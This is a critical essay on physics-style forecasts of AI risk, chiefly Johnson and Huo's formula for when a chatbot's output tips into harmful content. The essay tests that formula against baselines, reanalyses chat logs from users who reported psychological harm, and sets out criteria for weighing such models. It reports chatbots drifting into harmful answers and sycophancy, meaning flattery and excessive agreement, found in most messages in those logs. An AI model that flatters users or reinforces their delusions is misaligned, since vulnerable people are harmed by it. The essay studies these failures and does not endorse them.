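| Effective temperature | Before rounding | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.002 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.32 | 2 |

At a temperature of 1, the head is almost exactly balanced after one B, and raising the temperature by 1 percent doubles the formula's answer. Johnson and Huo use GPT-2 in their tests, a small OpenAI model from 2019 whose standard attention scaling corresponds to a temperature of 8.

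The answer is also sensitive to the vectors. An earlier example, from Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), uses A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.82, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.5), plus a third coordinate that is zero for all three. Each number is within 0.034 of its counterpart in the example above, but at a temperature of 1 the formula now gives 2.6, which rounds up to 3. This is mainly because the denominator is a small difference between two dot products, so a small error in either has a large effect.

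The theory can also give different answers to the same practical question. In April 2025 Johnson and Huo concluded that being polite to a chatbot has a negligible effect on tipping, because the vectors for polite words should be nearly perpendicular to those for the subject matter. In August they gave an example in which content such as politeness lies in the same plane as the other vectors and affects how soon the output tips. Either assumption could be right, and only measurements in a real model can show which one is.

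Johnson and Huo call the formula exact, which is true for the simplified head because the formula just rearranges the head's arithmetic. A simulation of the head will therefore always agree with the formula. All the data in the April paper came from such simulations, but evidence about chatbots has to come from trained models.

### Nineteen cases out of 21

The main test is in Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, posted in May 2026. It used seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters. Johnson and Huo asked every model three loaded questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people, plus a factual question as a control. For each question, they wrote six desirable phrases and six undesirable ones, passed them through the model, and averaged each set's vectors in the next-to-last layer to get B and D. They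 correctly predicted whether the tip would be immediate or delayed in 19 of the 21 loaded cases.

This tests direction more than timing. Predicting an immediate tip only requires checking whether the text has a larger dot product with D than with B. The temperature, the exponential and the denominator don't affect this comparison, so the rest of the formula could be replaced and it would still score 19. Johnson and Huo treat errors of one output as within the expected accuracy, which is a generous margin when n* is usually 0.

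The observations are not independent of the predictions either. To make a prediction, Johnson and Huo let the model add one token to the question, then compare the dot products of the result with B and D. They predict an immediate tip if the dot product with D is at least as large as the one with B. According to the February paper, they then let the model keep writing and record a tip at the first step where the same comparison favours D. For an immediate tip, the prediction and the observation apply the same comparison to the same text, so they should always agree. They did not always agree, so the calculations must have differed in some detail. Even so, agreement between them is weak evidence about what the models actually wrote.

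In a separate check of the writing itself, Johnson and Huo collected 704 sentences from the six smaller models and had Claude label each as desirable or undesirable. Their own labels matched Claude's. Claude's labels agreed with the vector method in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the false claim and has a similar vector. A safety alarm with this weakness would go off when a chatbot corrects a user's mistake.

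The labels also count off-topic and garbled sentences as undesirable. Models this small often write such sentences, so a tip in this test may be a shift into nonsense rather than harm.

### Why the baseline matters

Johnson and Huo compare their 19 correct answers with a baseline of 50 percent. Coin flips would do as well about once in 9,000 attempts. But 50 percent is too low a baseline if most tips are immediate, because a forecaster who always answers "immediate" would then be right most of the time.

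To their credit, Johnson and Huo reported that comparison in February, when they had tested only the six smaller models.

| Method | Correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Coin toss (expected) | 9 |
| Always "immediate" | 13 |
| Formula | 16 |

The formula got three more cases right than the simple rule. A method with a 72 percent chance of being right in each case, the simple rule's success rate, would get 16 or more out of 18 right about 9 percent of the time. The formula may well contain some information, but luck could explain this result.

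That calculation also wrongly treats the 18 cases as independent. They come from putting the same three questions to six models from three developers, with the same phrases used throughout. On two of the questions, the comparison of A·D with A·B favoured D in all six models. Such cases tend to be right or wrong together, so the probability of getting a high score by luck is greater than 0.09.

The May paper doesn't give the score for the simple rule of always answering "immediate" on all 21 cases. The formula went from 16 of 18 to 19 of 21, so it was presumably right on all three questions for the added 12-billion-parameter model. The simple rule would then score between 13 and 16 out of 21. Again assuming independent cases, the probability of matching the formula by luck would be about 0.004 if the rule scored 13 and 0.09 if it scored 16.

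A better test would use hundreds of questions, about half of them with delayed tips, and require the formula to predict n* itself. People who had not seen the predictions would mark where each answer went wrong. The test would also compare the formula with a program that reads the conversation so far and flags worrying text, since an operator would otherwise use that.

### Evidence from larger systems

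In the 12-billion-parameter model, Johnson and Huo tracked the gap between the two dot products from layer to layer. On loaded questions the gap grew to between 327 and 405 times its early size, compared with 25 times on the only factual control question. These multiples are hard to interpret because the early gap was close to zero, so a tiny change in it would change them greatly.

They also added the other parts of a standard transformer layer to the simplified head and ran it with 50 sets of weights, each a small random change to a very simple design. The full layer tipped every time, usually at step 5, while the simplified head tipped at step 4. Adding these parts therefore need not remove the effect, but training can produce weights quite different from the ones tested.

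For commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo rely on two reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In one, 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content. In the other, eight of ten chatbots gave harmful help in more than half of their responses, and rates across all ten ranged from 31 to 100 percent. The reports show that the problem exists, but they don't test the formula, because outsiders can't obtain these chatbots' vectors. Johnson and Huo match general features of the results, such as rates that differ by subject, to terms in their equation, but many other theories would also allow for that difference.

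### The Stanford chat logs

The May paper also reports a successful advance prediction, which would be stronger evidence than any of these tests. In March 2026, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from using them. Johnson and Huo examined 207,443 of the chatbot messages. They write that they had posted three predictions eleven months earlier:

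- The share of undesirable content so far affects the chatbot's next message more than the length of the conversation does.
- An undesirable message from the user is a strong immediate trigger.
- Once the chatbot's messages become undesirable, they tend to stay that way.

The paper they posted in April 2025 gives a formula for one attention head producing one response. Its main text states none of the three predictions and leaves more realistic models to future work. The May 2026 paper, which came out two months after the logs, derives the predictions by extending the formula to chats. A reader of the April paper might even have expected length to matter, because that paper attributes tipping to attention spreading thinner as the text grows.

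The regression estimated how three features of a conversation change the odds that the chatbot's next message is undesirable.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.7 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| Undesirable last message from the user | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

An odds ratio of 2.7 would raise a 10 percent chance to 23 percent. The analysis contains no vectors and no value of n*. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that it tests a behavioural consequence of their theory rather than the geometry itself.

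They argue that only their account fits all three rows. If chatbots simply got worse in long conversations, length would matter. If only the latest message counted, the second ratio would be much larger than the first. If topics merely persisted, they say, the first two ratios would be about equal.

The last step is wrong, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of all conversations are about a troubling subject, and 60 percent of the messages in them are undesirable, compared with 10 percent in the other half. No conversation ever tips from good to bad, and no message affects the next. If five of the first ten messages were undesirable, the subject is almost certainly troubling, and the chance that the next message is undesirable is about 60 percent. If only one of the ten was, the chance is about 10 percent. The latest message alone is a much weaker clue, giving a chance of 53 percent if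 it was undesirable and 25 percent if it wasn't. The length of the conversation has no effect on the chance. So topics that persist through a conversation are enough to make the share of earlier messages that were undesirable the best predictor of the next one.

A chatbot's tendency to go along with what people tell it is enough to explain the effect of the user's last message. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages in these logs.

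Comparing the sizes of the ratios is also risky because they depend on the units. If the share runs from 0 to 1, a ratio of 4.7 compares a history with no undesirable content to one made up entirely of it. A rise of ten percentage points would multiply the odds by only 1.17.

For the third prediction, Johnson and Huo found that undesirable chatbot messages cluster more than they would if the messages in each conversation were shuffled. The difference is 37 standard deviations, but that mostly reflects the large number of messages. The correlation between one chatbot message and the next was only 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling. A conversation that stays on a troubling subject for a while would produce the same clustering.

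The data also have limits. A language model labelled each message after reading it and the three before it, so a disturbing exchange could have influenced the next message's label and made undesirable messages seem to follow one another more often than they did. The model's agreement with human labellers was moderate, though close to their agreement with one another. The 207,443 messages come from only 19 people, and with so few people, the usual method of calculating error ranges tends to make the ranges too narrow. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. That was reasonable for a study of delusions, but it means we can't estimate from these logs how often an alarm based on the formula would go off in ordinary conversations.

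### Caveats, replies and an outside test

Johnson and Huo are more cautious in places than their headlines. In August 2025 they wrote that a model with many layers would behave only "very crudely" like the single head. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, posted in July 2026, they refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version and say that the theory doesn't cover every kind of failure. They report the 19 of 21 again, this time noting that the two outcomes were not equally common and that the cases were not independent. Johnson has also declared that he co-founded a firm that advises on using AI, and he says the firm is not directly related to the research.

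The July paper replaces the single head with a stack of layers. There, the output tips when the original conversation's share of the latest vector falls below a critical value, which is 0.08/0.19, or 42 percent, for the example vectors. Each extra layer adds back some of the original conversation, so a deeper model tips later. Depending on which limit is taken, the delay either soon stops growing with depth or grows without bound. A count calculated for one head can therefore be far too low for a real model, even if the mechanism is right.

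Johnson and Huo answer the objection that tipping is just random variation by pointing out that it also happens when a model always picks its most probable next token. That is a good answer, since such a model has no randomness left. Another objection is that safety training should prevent tipping. They accept that training can move the vectors far enough apart to do so in particular cases, but argue that it can't remove the competition between dot products. This is true, but any model that chooses the output with the highest score has such a competition, whether it is safe or not. The formula would be useful if a few phrases chosen in advance could also be used to predict which output will win, and when.

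The main outside test is of the formula's underlying physics. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) treated tokens as interacting spins, as Johnson and Huo do, and used the trained weights of every attention head in GPT-2 to work out which token should dominate next. When they suppressed the heads that best matched the theory, the output probabilities shifted as expected. Because they intervened in the model, this is better evidence for a mechanism than a correlation would be. But the evidence is for the spin picture of attention. They did not test n* or harmful answers, and no independent group seems to have tested n* yet.

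According to the July paper, legal commentators have already taken up the one-head version, and Johnson and Huo suggest that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk". A court could reasonably find that a company should have foreseen harmful answers, because testers have documented so many. The formula adds little to that argument until someone shows that it could have predicted a particular answer from a particular commercial chatbot.

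### A dated forecast for mid-2024

Johnson's group had earlier predicted, in the August 2023 preprint *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields*, that malicious actors would be using AI every day by early 2024. Johnson, Richard Sear and Lucia Illari published the final version, *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, in January 2024, with the date changed to mid-2024.

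The researchers based their predictions on a "Red Queen" analysis, which describes attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. According to New Atlas, they extrapolated from the escalation of automated attacks on US financial markets in 2008 and of Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013. Two cases are very few, and neither involved generative AI or social media. The researchers stressed that their predictions were necessarily speculative, SciTechDaily reported. George Washington University's press release, *Predicting and Controlling Bad Actor AI Activity* (2024), called the work the first quantitative scientific analysis of how bad actors would misuse AI globally.

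The forecast was public and had a deadline, but it defined the event too loosely to be proved wrong. The group had mapped malicious communities on 23 platforms, according to Scientific American. If one AI-made fake post a day on any of them counts, the forecast was almost certain to come true, and may have been true before it was published. *AI-driven disinformation* describes a Russian network of nearly 1,000 AI-created fake accounts that US authorities exposed in July 2024. A network of that size could easily have posted every day.

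The stronger reading, that AI attacks would escalate enough to threaten elections, was less accurate. The Atlantic Council (2024) wrote in October that concern about AI disinformation had eased as the US election approached. It quoted a Microsoft report from August, which found that nearly all the actors it tracked wanted to use AI but many had gone back to simpler methods, such as putting a trusted logo on a false story.

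The forecast therefore probably came true in its weakest sense, but it deserves little credit for that. It also gave no baseline, such as the frequency of malicious AI posts in late 2023, so nobody can tell how much escalation it predicted. A forecast of how many AI-run networks the large platforms would remove between April and June 2024 could have been wrong, and would have been much more informative if right.

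## Criteria for weighing a physics-style claim about AI risk

The record so far covers markets, elections, epidemics, ecosystems and AI models.

| Claim | Kind | Made beforehand? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order four times as large moves the price twice as far | Pattern | Yes, before the Tokyo data | Held |
| Large stock returns have a tail exponent near 3 | Pattern | For India, not for the US | Held in both |
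| GPT-4's final loss | Pattern | Yes, but published afterwards | Very accurate |
| Most incomes follow an exponential curve | Pattern | In part | Held for most earners, but money exchange doesn't explain it |
| Many networks are scale-free | Pattern | No | 4 percent met the strictest standard |
| AI agents keep or drop an opinion at a computed boundary | Threshold | Yes | Held in simulations |
| Yeast recovers more slowly near collapse | Threshold | Yes | Held |
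| The same slowing warns of sudden changes in lakes | Threshold | No | Little better than guessing |
| Winners of four votes (Galam) | Threshold | Yes | Three right, as with the final polls |
| British output in spring 2020 | Mechanism | Yes | Missed by 0.6 points |
| Weekly COVID-19 deaths | Mechanism | Yes | 23 percent less error than the baseline |
| One bank's failure rarely spreads | Mechanism | Yes | Missed how the 2008 crisis spread |
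| Population becomes infinite in 2026 | Timing | Yes | Failed |
| Four bubbles end in stated windows | Timing | Yes, sealed | Two did, one had already ended, one unclear |
| Seven technology shares turn on stated dates | Timing | Yes | All fell, but five dates were wrong |
| US unrest peaks around 2020 | Timing | Yes | Roughly right, but the size was never stated |
| The Atlantic circulation collapses around 2065 | Timing | Yes | Open, with a disputed method |
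| Malicious actors use AI daily by mid-2024 | Timing | Yes | True only in its weakest sense |
| A chatbot turns harmful after n* outputs (Johnson and Huo) | Timing | The formula, not the test results | 19 of 21, against perhaps 13 to 16 for a simple rule |

Most of the claims that proved correct describe what follows from a condition that someone could measure or control. OpenAI chose how much computing power to give GPT-4, the lockdown had already begun when the Oxford group forecast British output, and the MIT team diluted the yeast itself. The clearest failures also required a forecast of the condition itself. Von Foerster's date depended on birth rates staying high, and Galam had to guess the hidden prejudices of American voters in 2020.

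There are exceptions. The bank simulations started from a known condition, the failure of one bank, and still missed how the crisis spread because they left out panic and forced sales. Turchin forecast a date and got it roughly right.

The distinction is also only a hypothesis, since anyone can find a rule that fits outcomes they already know. The table has only nineteen cases, several come from the same people, and they are not a random sample. People remember spectacular successes and failures and forget the rest, so a success rate calculated from the table would mean very little.

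### What it means to give a model weight

A calculated probability is only right if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The full probability of an event is

P(event) = w × P(event if the model is adequate) + (1 − w) × P(event if it is not).

A natural weight for a model's forecast is w, the chance that the model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to the probability of the event if the model is inadequate. That probability is hard to estimate, but a baseline rate is a reasonable start. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance of a serious failure this year, and such failures usually happen in 2 percent of years. If w is 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2, or 5.8 percent.

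An adequate model needs an adequate theory, a suitable way of applying it and correct calculations. If each has a 90 percent chance of being good enough, given that the ones before it are, w is only 0.73. Calculations fail more often than people expect. Ord and colleagues cite a check that found errors in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The first Chinchilla constants and the Ditlevsens' code for their Atlantic forecast both needed correcting.

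### Seven steps

The steps run roughly from cheap to expensive. Identifying the claim takes only careful reading, while checking a mechanism may take an experiment.

1. Identify the kind of claim. Authors often support a date with evidence for a pattern. Von Foerster's curve fitted the past closely, but his date was still wrong. A claim that mixes several kinds should be split, and each part needs its own evidence.

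2. Name the measured variable. The square-root law uses quantities that an exchange records, while IMD's AI Safety Clock counts minutes to midnight, which nobody can measure.

3. Test the pattern against rivals. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tried the formula for market crashes on simulated networks. It gave early and accurate warnings when the failures really had the formula's shrinking oscillations. But it also fitted data without them closely enough to give false confidence. The paper's remedy is to check whether the data show distinct oscillations before trusting the fit.

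4. Look for independent evidence of the mechanism, which means evidence other than the pattern it was meant to explain. Two theories of price impact gave the right average exponent, and both failed when Sato and Kanazawa compared individual stocks.

5. Demand a forecast made beforehand, a scoring rule and a baseline. When Woodard and colleagues sealed their second round of bubble forecasts in May 2010, they were still working out how to measure success. The baseline matters as much, since always answering "immediate" did nearly as well as the formula in Johnson and Huo's chatbot test.

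6. Ask whether people or developers will adapt. The doomsday forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children.

7. Check that the tested systems resemble the ones at issue. Johnson and Huo tested their formula on models with at most 12 billion parameters, and Huo and Johnson later calculated that extra layers delay the tip.

| Step | Pass | Fail | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Weigh each part separately | No weight as a forecast | Assume the weakest reading the wording allows |
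| Variable | Go on | No weight for a threshold or date | Try each plausible substitute and use the whole range of results |
| Rivals | Use the pattern within the range of the data | Drop it and everything that depends on it | Calculate with each surviving curve |
| Mechanism | Use it to predict the effects of a new policy | Keep the pattern but not the explanation | Prefer actions that work under every plausible mechanism |
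| Forecast and baseline | Raise the weight with each independent success | Cut the weight and wait for new forecasts | Stay close to the baseline |
| Adaptation | Keep the weight | Read the forecast as what happens if nobody responds | Measure again after each new model or policy |
| Resemblance | Keep the weight | Treat the result as a reason to test the real system | Lower the weight until someone runs that test |

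A success should raise the weight w more when the baseline is right less often. Suppose an adequate model would be right 80 percent of the time, and an inadequate one would be right only as often as the baseline. Each success then multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by 0.8 divided by the baseline's success rate. If the baseline is right half the time, five independent successes in a row raise w from 0.1 to 0.54, and a miss after that lowers it to 0.32. If the baseline is right 72 percent of the time, as the simple rule was in the chatbot test, the same five successes raise w only to 0.16.

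A baseline can be very strong without anyone noticing. In the network study, the simulated collapses came at about step 3,096, give or take 21 steps. Someone who had watched a few earlier runs could have forecast the next collapse very well without a formula.

### Alarms and base rates

Suppose 2 percent of periods contain a crisis, and an alarm sounds in 80 percent of those periods and 20 percent of calm ones. In 1,000 periods there are 20 crises, and the alarm sounds in 16 of them. It also sounds in 196 of the 980 calm periods. So 16 of the 212 alarms are correct, or about 7.5 percent.

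This alarm is still informative. An alarm raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 2 to 7.5 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.5 percent. But for half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate in calm periods would have to fall from 20 to about 1.6 percent.

Confusing the 80 percent with the 7.5 percent is an old mistake. Boettiger and Hastings recall a California trial in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, several people might match, so the figure was not the chance that the defendant was innocent.

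Real alarms can be much less reliable than the one in this example. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) set two methods to catch 90 percent of approaching transitions and measured how often each gave a false alarm. One method looks for rising variance, and the other compares fitted models by their likelihood. The table lists these false alarm rates and adds how often an alarm would be right if 2 percent of periods included a crisis.

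| Data | False alarms, variance | Alarms that are right | False alarms, likelihood | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 49% | 3.6% | 55% | 3.2% |
| Laboratory culture | 81% | 2.2% | 35% | 5.0% |
| Glaciation record | 93% | 1.9% | 0% | All |

In the laboratory culture and the glaciation record, a variance alarm would barely change the estimated chance of a crisis. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one record and assumes the fitted models are adequate.

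Weighing a warning requires knowing how often similar warnings have been false. Economists at Cambridge and London Business School had a language model score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that their index put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 percent in September 2026, compared with 94 percent before the dot-com crash. The economists also found that financial writers often raise false alarms. An investor would need to know how often the index has been that high without a crash following. The probability of being in a bubble also doesn't indicate when the bubble will end.

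### An invented claim, step by step

Suppose a consultancy publishes a warning about a bank that uses AI agents to write software. (The warning and its figures are invented.) The consultancy predicts that faulty code changes will spread from system to system once agents approve more than 60 percent of one another's changes. It says the chance of a major outage will then rise to 40 percent a month, and the bank will have one by the end of June 2027. The evidence is a power law fitted to 80 past outages of all sizes, a simulation of 200 agents, and a warning signal that preceded nine of the bank's last ten major outages.

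This forecast contains four claims: a power law in the sizes of outages, a mechanism by which faults spread, a threshold at 60 percent, and a date. The power law supports neither the threshold nor the date. The variable behind the threshold can be measured from the bank's logs, which record who approved each change. "Major outage" needs a definition, such as payments failing for more than four hours.

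A lognormal fits the bank's 80 outages about as well as the power law does. The bank can't tell which is right, so it should estimate the cost of its worst outages with both. It also can't yet tell whether faults spread between systems, because all its agents run the same model and one flaw could lead many of them to approve the same kind of bad change without any contagion. Engineers could test for spread by planting a harmless fault in one system and checking whether it reaches the others.

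The warning signal is less impressive once the calm months are counted. Over ten years it appeared before nine of the ten months with a major outage, but also before 33 of the 110 months without one. The chance of an outage after a signal is therefore 9 in 42, or 21 percent, compared with 8 percent in an average month. The signal is useful, but it will probably do worse on months that the consultancy hadn't seen when it chose the signal.

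The date is much weaker because, at ten outages in 120 months, the bank has a 46 percent chance of at least one in any seven months. The consultancy could easily be right in June 2027 without knowing anything about AI. The date could also be wrong even though the threshold is right, if the bank reads the warning and adds human reviewers. A better forecast would be that the monthly rate of outages at least doubles if agents approve more than 60 percent of changes.

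Finally, the claim fails this step because the simulated agents ran a small open-weight model with no automated tests, while the bank's agents run a commercial model and every change has to pass automated tests.

The date deserves almost no weight. The threshold might deserve a w of 0.1, though that figure has to be a judgement. Above 60 percent, the monthly chance of an outage would then be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 8.3, or 11.5 percent. The increase from 8.3 percent is too small to justify removing the agents, but it is a good reason to run the planted-fault test on a copy of the bank's systems, with agents approving 30, 50 and then 70 percent of the changes.

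### Combining a model with other forecasts

Trend extrapolation works well for quantities that have changed smoothly, such as a language model's loss. Experts can consider news that no formula includes. A model of the mechanism helps most when conditions fall outside the range of past data, as they did during Britain's lockdown.

Human judgement is best documented in forecasting contests, where AI systems now do about as well as people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between equally good teams about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters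 on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but calls them close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

Good forecasts from AI systems are now easy to get, which raises the standard for physics-style models. For any question with a resolution date, an AI system's forecast is a better baseline than "no change". But forecasting contests mostly score questions that resolve within months, so a good record in them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes.

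Averaging forecasts usually helps, as it did for predictions of COVID-19 deaths, but including every forecaster can make the average less accurate. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Weights should therefore depend on forecasters' past scores on similar questions, where they exist.

Suppose experts give an event a 5 percent chance, a trend gives 8 percent and a forecasting contest gives 3 percent, for an average of 5.3 percent. A physics-style model gives 40 percent. If the model gets a weight of 0.1, the combined figure is 8.8 percent, and if it gets 0.2, the figure is 12.3 percent. Since the weight is partly a guess, reporting the range is more honest than reporting either figure alone. The experts should give their estimates before they see the model's, so that the model isn't counted twice.

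### When a weak model still justifies action

A precaution is worth its cost if

cost < (reduction in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm).

A model far too weak to predict when an AI failure will happen may still help an engineer decide what to monitor. If the failure would cost $1 billion, monitoring that costs $200,000 a year pays for itself by cutting the yearly probability of failure by 0.02 percentage points.

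A stress test examines what would happen in a given scenario, such as a widely used AI model going offline for two days or every trading agent receiving the same false headline. It doesn't require a probability, so a physics-style model only has to suggest a plausible scenario. The best precautions also work under more than one explanation, as hard loss limits did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

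If the harm is large enough, this arithmetic can justify any expense based on a guess. So there should be some evidence that the precaution works, and an expensive or irreversible measure needs a much better model than a cheap one.

A low risk estimate from a weak model is also a poor reason to relax. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

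### Risks with no precedent

Strict criteria, such as a record of successful forecasts, could lead someone to ignore a correct warning about AI until it is too late. A catastrophe that has never happened has no base rate and no earlier cases to test a formula on. Sornette's group met a milder version of this problem. Great bubbles burst only once or twice a decade, so Woodard and colleagues judged that testing forecasts of them would take too long "in relation to, say, an academic career" and forecast moderate bubbles instead.

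The criteria measure how far to trust a model's figure, not the size of the risk. If the model's weight w is close to zero, the estimate depends almost entirely on the probability of the event given that the model is inadequate, which can be large. Kasirzadeh's argument gives no usable forecast, but AI harms could still accumulate until institutions collapse. The case for taking that possibility seriously has to come from other evidence and arguments.

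Lower standards wouldn't help much in identifying the real dangers either, because they would admit many false warnings along with the true ones. In 1960 an infinite population was an unprecedented danger, supported by an equation that gave a date for it. A government that trusted the equation might have forced people to have fewer children, even though birth rates were about to fall anyway.

An unprecedented event often has parts that researchers can test now. Nobody has seen AI agents cause a worldwide market crash, but Wang and Saxena could measure how often AI agents sell after a hoax. Such tests can show whether a step in the argument is wrong, but they don't give the probability of the whole event.

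Some correct warnings will still get too little weight, and some disasters will come with no warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, concede that we may never be able to detect the approach of a transition that happens purely by chance. Protection against such transitions has to work without advance warning. Examples include automatic trading halts and a hospital's ability to keep treating patients when its AI systems are down.
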